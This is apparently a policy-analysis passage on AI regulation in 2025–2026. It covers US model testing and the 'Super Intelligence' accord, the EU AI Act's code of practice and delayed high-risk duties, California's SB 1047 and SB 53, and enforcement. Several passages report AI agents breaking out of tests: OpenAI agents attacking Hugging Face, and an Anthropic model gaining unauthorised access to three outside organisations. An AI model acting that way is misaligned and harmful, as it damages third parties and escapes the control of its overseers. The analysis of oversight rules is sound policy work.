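The Trump administration kept one important piece of Biden's policy, an institute that the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center evaluate their models before release. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the center would look at misuse and at risks to cybersecurity and national security.

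In June Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

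Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. That seems right, at least for the largest developers, because a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's product will be reluctant to refuse a "voluntary" review. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not see what a model needed to pass.

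Biden's reporting duty had been milder, because a developer that filed its report could release any model. It was also more predictable, because Biden had published the threshold in advance and applied it to every company, whereas the Commerce Department acted against particular models in June 2026.

The administration's change of course is less contradictory than it looks, because the 2026 controls were mostly about security. Biden's AI order had also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection, and Trump's supporters disliked much of that. Even the June 2025 order that cancelled the checks on software suppliers had required defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to start tracking vulnerabilities in AI systems. As models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws, officials who opposed regulating AI in general had a reason to want control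 over the strongest models. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer made the danger easier to see.

### The September Accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed what the White House called an accord on "Super Intelligence", its name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Amazon and Microsoft had both signed Biden's commitments but did not sign this accord.

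Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the tech companies accepted four layers of control, including internal monitoring and independent audits. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The text set no dates. The administration's AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), met the companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines. Under the resulting deadlines, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will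 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

This is a noticeable change for SpaceX, since xAI's safety framework had dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have less to do because they have already let outside assessors in. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House also said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

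The commitments are much looser about what the auditors will do. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, which aren't due until a month after it is due to hire its auditor. The auditor might help write them, which could improve them but would leave it checking its own work. Microsoft similarly chose the requirements for its Windows 2000 certificate, although it had to state them publicly. The companies said only that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

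In January 2026 the budget office stopped requiring software suppliers to sign a statement about their security, partly because of the burden. Eleven months later the same administration was asking AI companies to pay for outside auditors, which costs far more than signing a statement. The six companies can easily afford audits that most of the government's software suppliers could not. But the AI companies can also withdraw without breaking any law.

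The White House was weighing whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would require an act of Congress or a rule from an agency with the legal power to issue one. A rule would be harder for a later administration to undo than an order or a memo, because repealing it would normally require the agency to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court if someone sued. A rule would also take longer to make. Biden's officials had almost 15 months to turn the reporting duty for AI developers into a rule and more than three and a half years to write software attestations into the purchasing rules, but they finished neither.

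## European and Californian AI rules from draft to law

Unlike the White House accord, the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI are legally binding, but neither spells out everything a developer has to do. The EU leaves much of the detail to a code of practice and technical standards, while California mostly leaves it to each developer's own safety framework. This gave companies, campaigners and governments further chances to strengthen or weaken the requirements.

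### How the AI Act relies on a code and on standards

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Some cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

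The Act provides for a code of practice to cover details it leaves open, such as which tests to run and how low a risk must be. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must find another way to show the European Commission that it meets them.

Another set of duties covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI that acts as a safety component in toys or medical devices. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical details. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the law. Following a code of practice does not give a company that presumption, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended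 the Act.

### Which risks developers must assess

Thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code from October 2024. They had received nearly 430 submissions when they released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that November. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and campaign groups took part, and the developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

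The list of risks that every signatory had to assess shrank from six to four between the first and third drafts. The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, treated automated AI research as part of the risk of losing human oversight. The March 2025 third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose whether to consider.

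Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The digital rights group CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that general-purpose AI models would amplify existing harms on an unprecedented scale because so many applications would be built on them. It also thought the draft was inconsistent with international practice.

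The Act gave the drafters some support. It defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and discrimination is not specific to those capabilities because small models can discriminate too. But the same definition refers to harm to fundamental rights, so the critics' reading was at least as reasonable.

Microsoft wanted an even shorter list. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asked the drafters to make manipulation an optional item on it, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on the product someone builds with a model. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economy ministry in April 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) in Germany's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister. The argument has some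 merit, but researchers can measure how persuasive a model is before anyone builds a product with it.

The final text, published on 10 July 2025, kept manipulation among the four compulsory risks. It also required each signatory to look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories that include fundamental rights. Members of parliament and campaigners thus recovered part of what the third draft had removed, because developers must again consider discrimination, though each developer decides whether its model poses a systemic risk of it.

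### When developers need outside evaluators

The first draft included a measure for independent experts to assess risks and safeguards. In the second, the drafters added that developers should give outside evaluators enough time, engineering help and computing power, along with "non-restrictive" access to models. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025) objected that this went far beyond normal practice, in which a few chosen assessors worked under strict security and confidentiality rules. It asked the drafters to accept alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

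After the third draft, Microsoft asked for outside assessment to be optional. It pointed out that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and that few people were qualified to do the work. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, tech industry bodies also called such assessments "burdensome". The director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft "considerably diluted" overall but welcomed the change that made outside assessment harder to avoid.

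Assessors were indeed scarce in 2025. But Microsoft also proposed encouraging outside assessment before release only when several conditions held, including that the developer lacked the expertise to do the work itself. That would have exempted the largest companies, and it overlooked the main reason for using outside assessors, which is that they don't profit from the model's release.

The final code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Microsoft failed to get evaluation made optional, but the second exception addresses its complaint about the shortage of evaluators. That exception could become a loophole if developers are too strict about who counts as qualified.

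### What the public gets to see

The code's publication requirements weakened most clearly. The first draft would have required developers to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive passages removed. Under the final text, developers send these documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

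The drafters also wrote documentation rules for every general-purpose model, however safe. The transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced a form where developers could record this information in one place. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the draft obliged developers to publish only their contact details. Regulators can use the completed forms to learn a model's size and training compute, which most large developers refuse to tell the public.

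Microsoft also wanted the form to require less detail. It asked to give ranges instead of exact amounts of training data, and to leave out how its developers made synthetic data, because these details could reveal trade secrets. However, the regulators who receive the form must keep it confidential.

The third draft also removed a way for readers to check whether a developer was complying. It dropped the performance indicators that the second draft had attached to many commitments, in order to give developers more flexibility in how they met the code's aims (LexisNexis, 2025). Some of these indicators were worth removing. Microsoft had complained about having to commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours, which is easy to check but is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

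### Who got what they wanted

Neither side was satisfied with the third draft. Twelve digital industry associations called it "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the influence of large American companies might turn the code into a meaningless document that merely approved their existing practices.

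His warning was too pessimistic about the final text. Industry got fewer indicators, less publication and a text that the German association Bitkom found simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts (*EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter*, 2025). But the drafters kept the requirements on manipulation and outside evaluation, the two that Microsoft had most plainly asked them to make optional. The submissions show what each group wanted but not whether they changed anyone's mind, so a match between a request and an edit is only weak evidence of influence.

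Most of the leading Western developers, including Microsoft, signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act had let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which might have put more pressure on companies that had not signed. The 2026 regulation removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect".

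### Late standards and the deferral of high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write the supporting standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies argued that they could not prepare properly for the law without the standards that explained how to comply with it.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up delayed standards by letting them skip the final vote if they passed the earlier round of comments and voting. This would save months but remove one of the last chances for a national body to object to a weakened requirement.

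Campaigners were already worried about who was writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the responsible committee worked for companies or consultancies. Industry usually replies that standards need people who know how the technology works, and that any interested group can apply to take part through its national standards body. Both points are true, but few campaign groups can spare the staff time. The count doesn't show who prevailed in the committee, because national bodies cast the formal votes.

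In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the standards:

| | Original date | November 2025 proposal | Now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

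The Commission's proposal would have given companies on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, because late standards could postpone their own duties. Parliament and the member states dropped the link between the standards and the start of the duties, and chose fixed dates instead. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready. But lawmakers also gave companies the longest delay the Commission had suggested.

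Parliament voted on its amendments in March 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work that competitors who were behind could now postpone.

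The regulation attributes the deferral to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. Its preamble describes the changes as a way to help companies comply "without reducing the level of protection". The requirements are mostly the same, but they will start too late to protect someone rejected by a faulty hiring program in 2027, whom the original timetable would have covered.

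The delay can also permanently exempt some products. If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For a medical device that hardly changes, the exemption could last for years. Software usually changes more often, but its maker has a reason to argue that each update was too small to count as a design change.

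In the same regulation, lawmakers also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers decided to move the high-risk requirements for machinery into separate machinery rules, which the Commission has to write in time for August 2028. They also banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. After data protection authorities objected, they kept a registration duty that the Commission had proposed to remove. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes.

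### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year. Wiener then introduced a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed into law on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | No such duty, and fines of up to $1 million per violation of the rules on publishing, reporting and following the framework |
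| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None |
| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Publication | The safety plan and the audit report, with redactions | The safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

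SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, a ban that SB 53 does not include. Both bills protect employees who report dangers, and both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The bills' penalties also differ greatly. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing power for a model could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, however much harm follows.

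OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed SB 1047. They argued that a developer could not foresee everything people might do with its model, and that the risk of being sued would discourage companies from letting others download their models. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

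Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He thought the bill might give people a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models while smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That was a fair criticism, but SB 53 has a similar threshold. Newsom also appointed a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener followed much of this advice.

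SB 53 faced less opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, and so did campaign groups that had backed SB 1047. Some trade associations still objected, and OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's code as complying with California's rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that before the final vote.

The duties that survived in SB 53 mostly resemble what the leading developers already did voluntarily. Several had published frameworks and reports on new models, while none had accepted general liability for catastrophes. This overlap made the bill much easier to pass, but it also made the law less useful against a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it exactly.

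### Explaining changes to a safety framework

Both regimes expect developers to revise their frameworks. California's law gives developers thirty days to publish and justify a "material modification" but doesn't define that term. The EU's code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and to write a changelog explaining how and why each new version differs, which they must give to the AI Office within five business days.

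A developer may be able to meet these duties without saying exactly what it changed. For example, a developer that doubles the time between its tests and drops an outside reviewer might write that it has "simplified its evaluation process in the light of experience". This gives a reason and describes the change in general terms, so it could well satisfy both rules, but someone who relied on the outside reviewer would not learn that the reviewer was gone.

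Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list every change and state whether it makes the text stricter or weaker. In the example, the list would have one entry for the longer interval and one for the missing reviewer. The list would also help auditors, who check a developer's conduct against its current text and may not realise that last year's text was stricter. Zhu found no drop in unexplained changes after California's law took effect, although the comparison covers only eight revisions.

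Such a list would take little work, since a developer that revises a policy carefully should already know what it is changing. A marked-up copy would take even less, but developers could hide an important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits. Companies and critics would sometimes disagree about whether a change weakened the policy, but at least they would be arguing about the same change. The AI Office already receives each version from every signatory, so it could also compare them itself.

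### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, inspect models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Procedural rules followed on 10 August, covering how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces these rules.

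The first cases concern the AI agents that broke out of tests that summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged these insufficient and formally requested more. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the office was asking about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

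On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may struggle to win these cases, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. There is some support for this argument in the Act, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. The exemption also makes more sense for a test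 that stays inside the laboratory than for one that breaks into another company's computers.

The AI Office has few people to supervise companies that employ thousands. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The first public dispute over California's SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, ambiguity in a framework makes the company's legal duties ambiguous too.

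### Did the laws raise, fix or lower voluntary practice?

The laws raised the minimum required of large AI developers. In California, they must now publish a framework, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. In Europe, signatories of the code also need outside evaluation for many of their new models. Before these laws, a company could decline to do any of this, as several signatories of the Seoul commitments did when they failed to publish a framework.

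But the laws did not stop companies from dropping voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although California's law was already in force and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for six months. Neither law required the promise, so Anthropic only had to publish the new text and explain the change.

The laws may also weaken safety practices in some respects. As Stelling and colleagues point out, California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely. A legal minimum can also become standard practice, as Microsoft's move to yearly framework discussions suggests.

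There is little sign yet that this has happened on a large scale. Zhu's figures show developers weakening their commitments at about the same rate before and after January 2026. The EU's code protects against it better than California's law does, because the code sets out what a framework must contain. If a signatory deleted outside evaluation from its framework, the code would still require it, but a developer in California that did the same would remove the commitment that the state could enforce.
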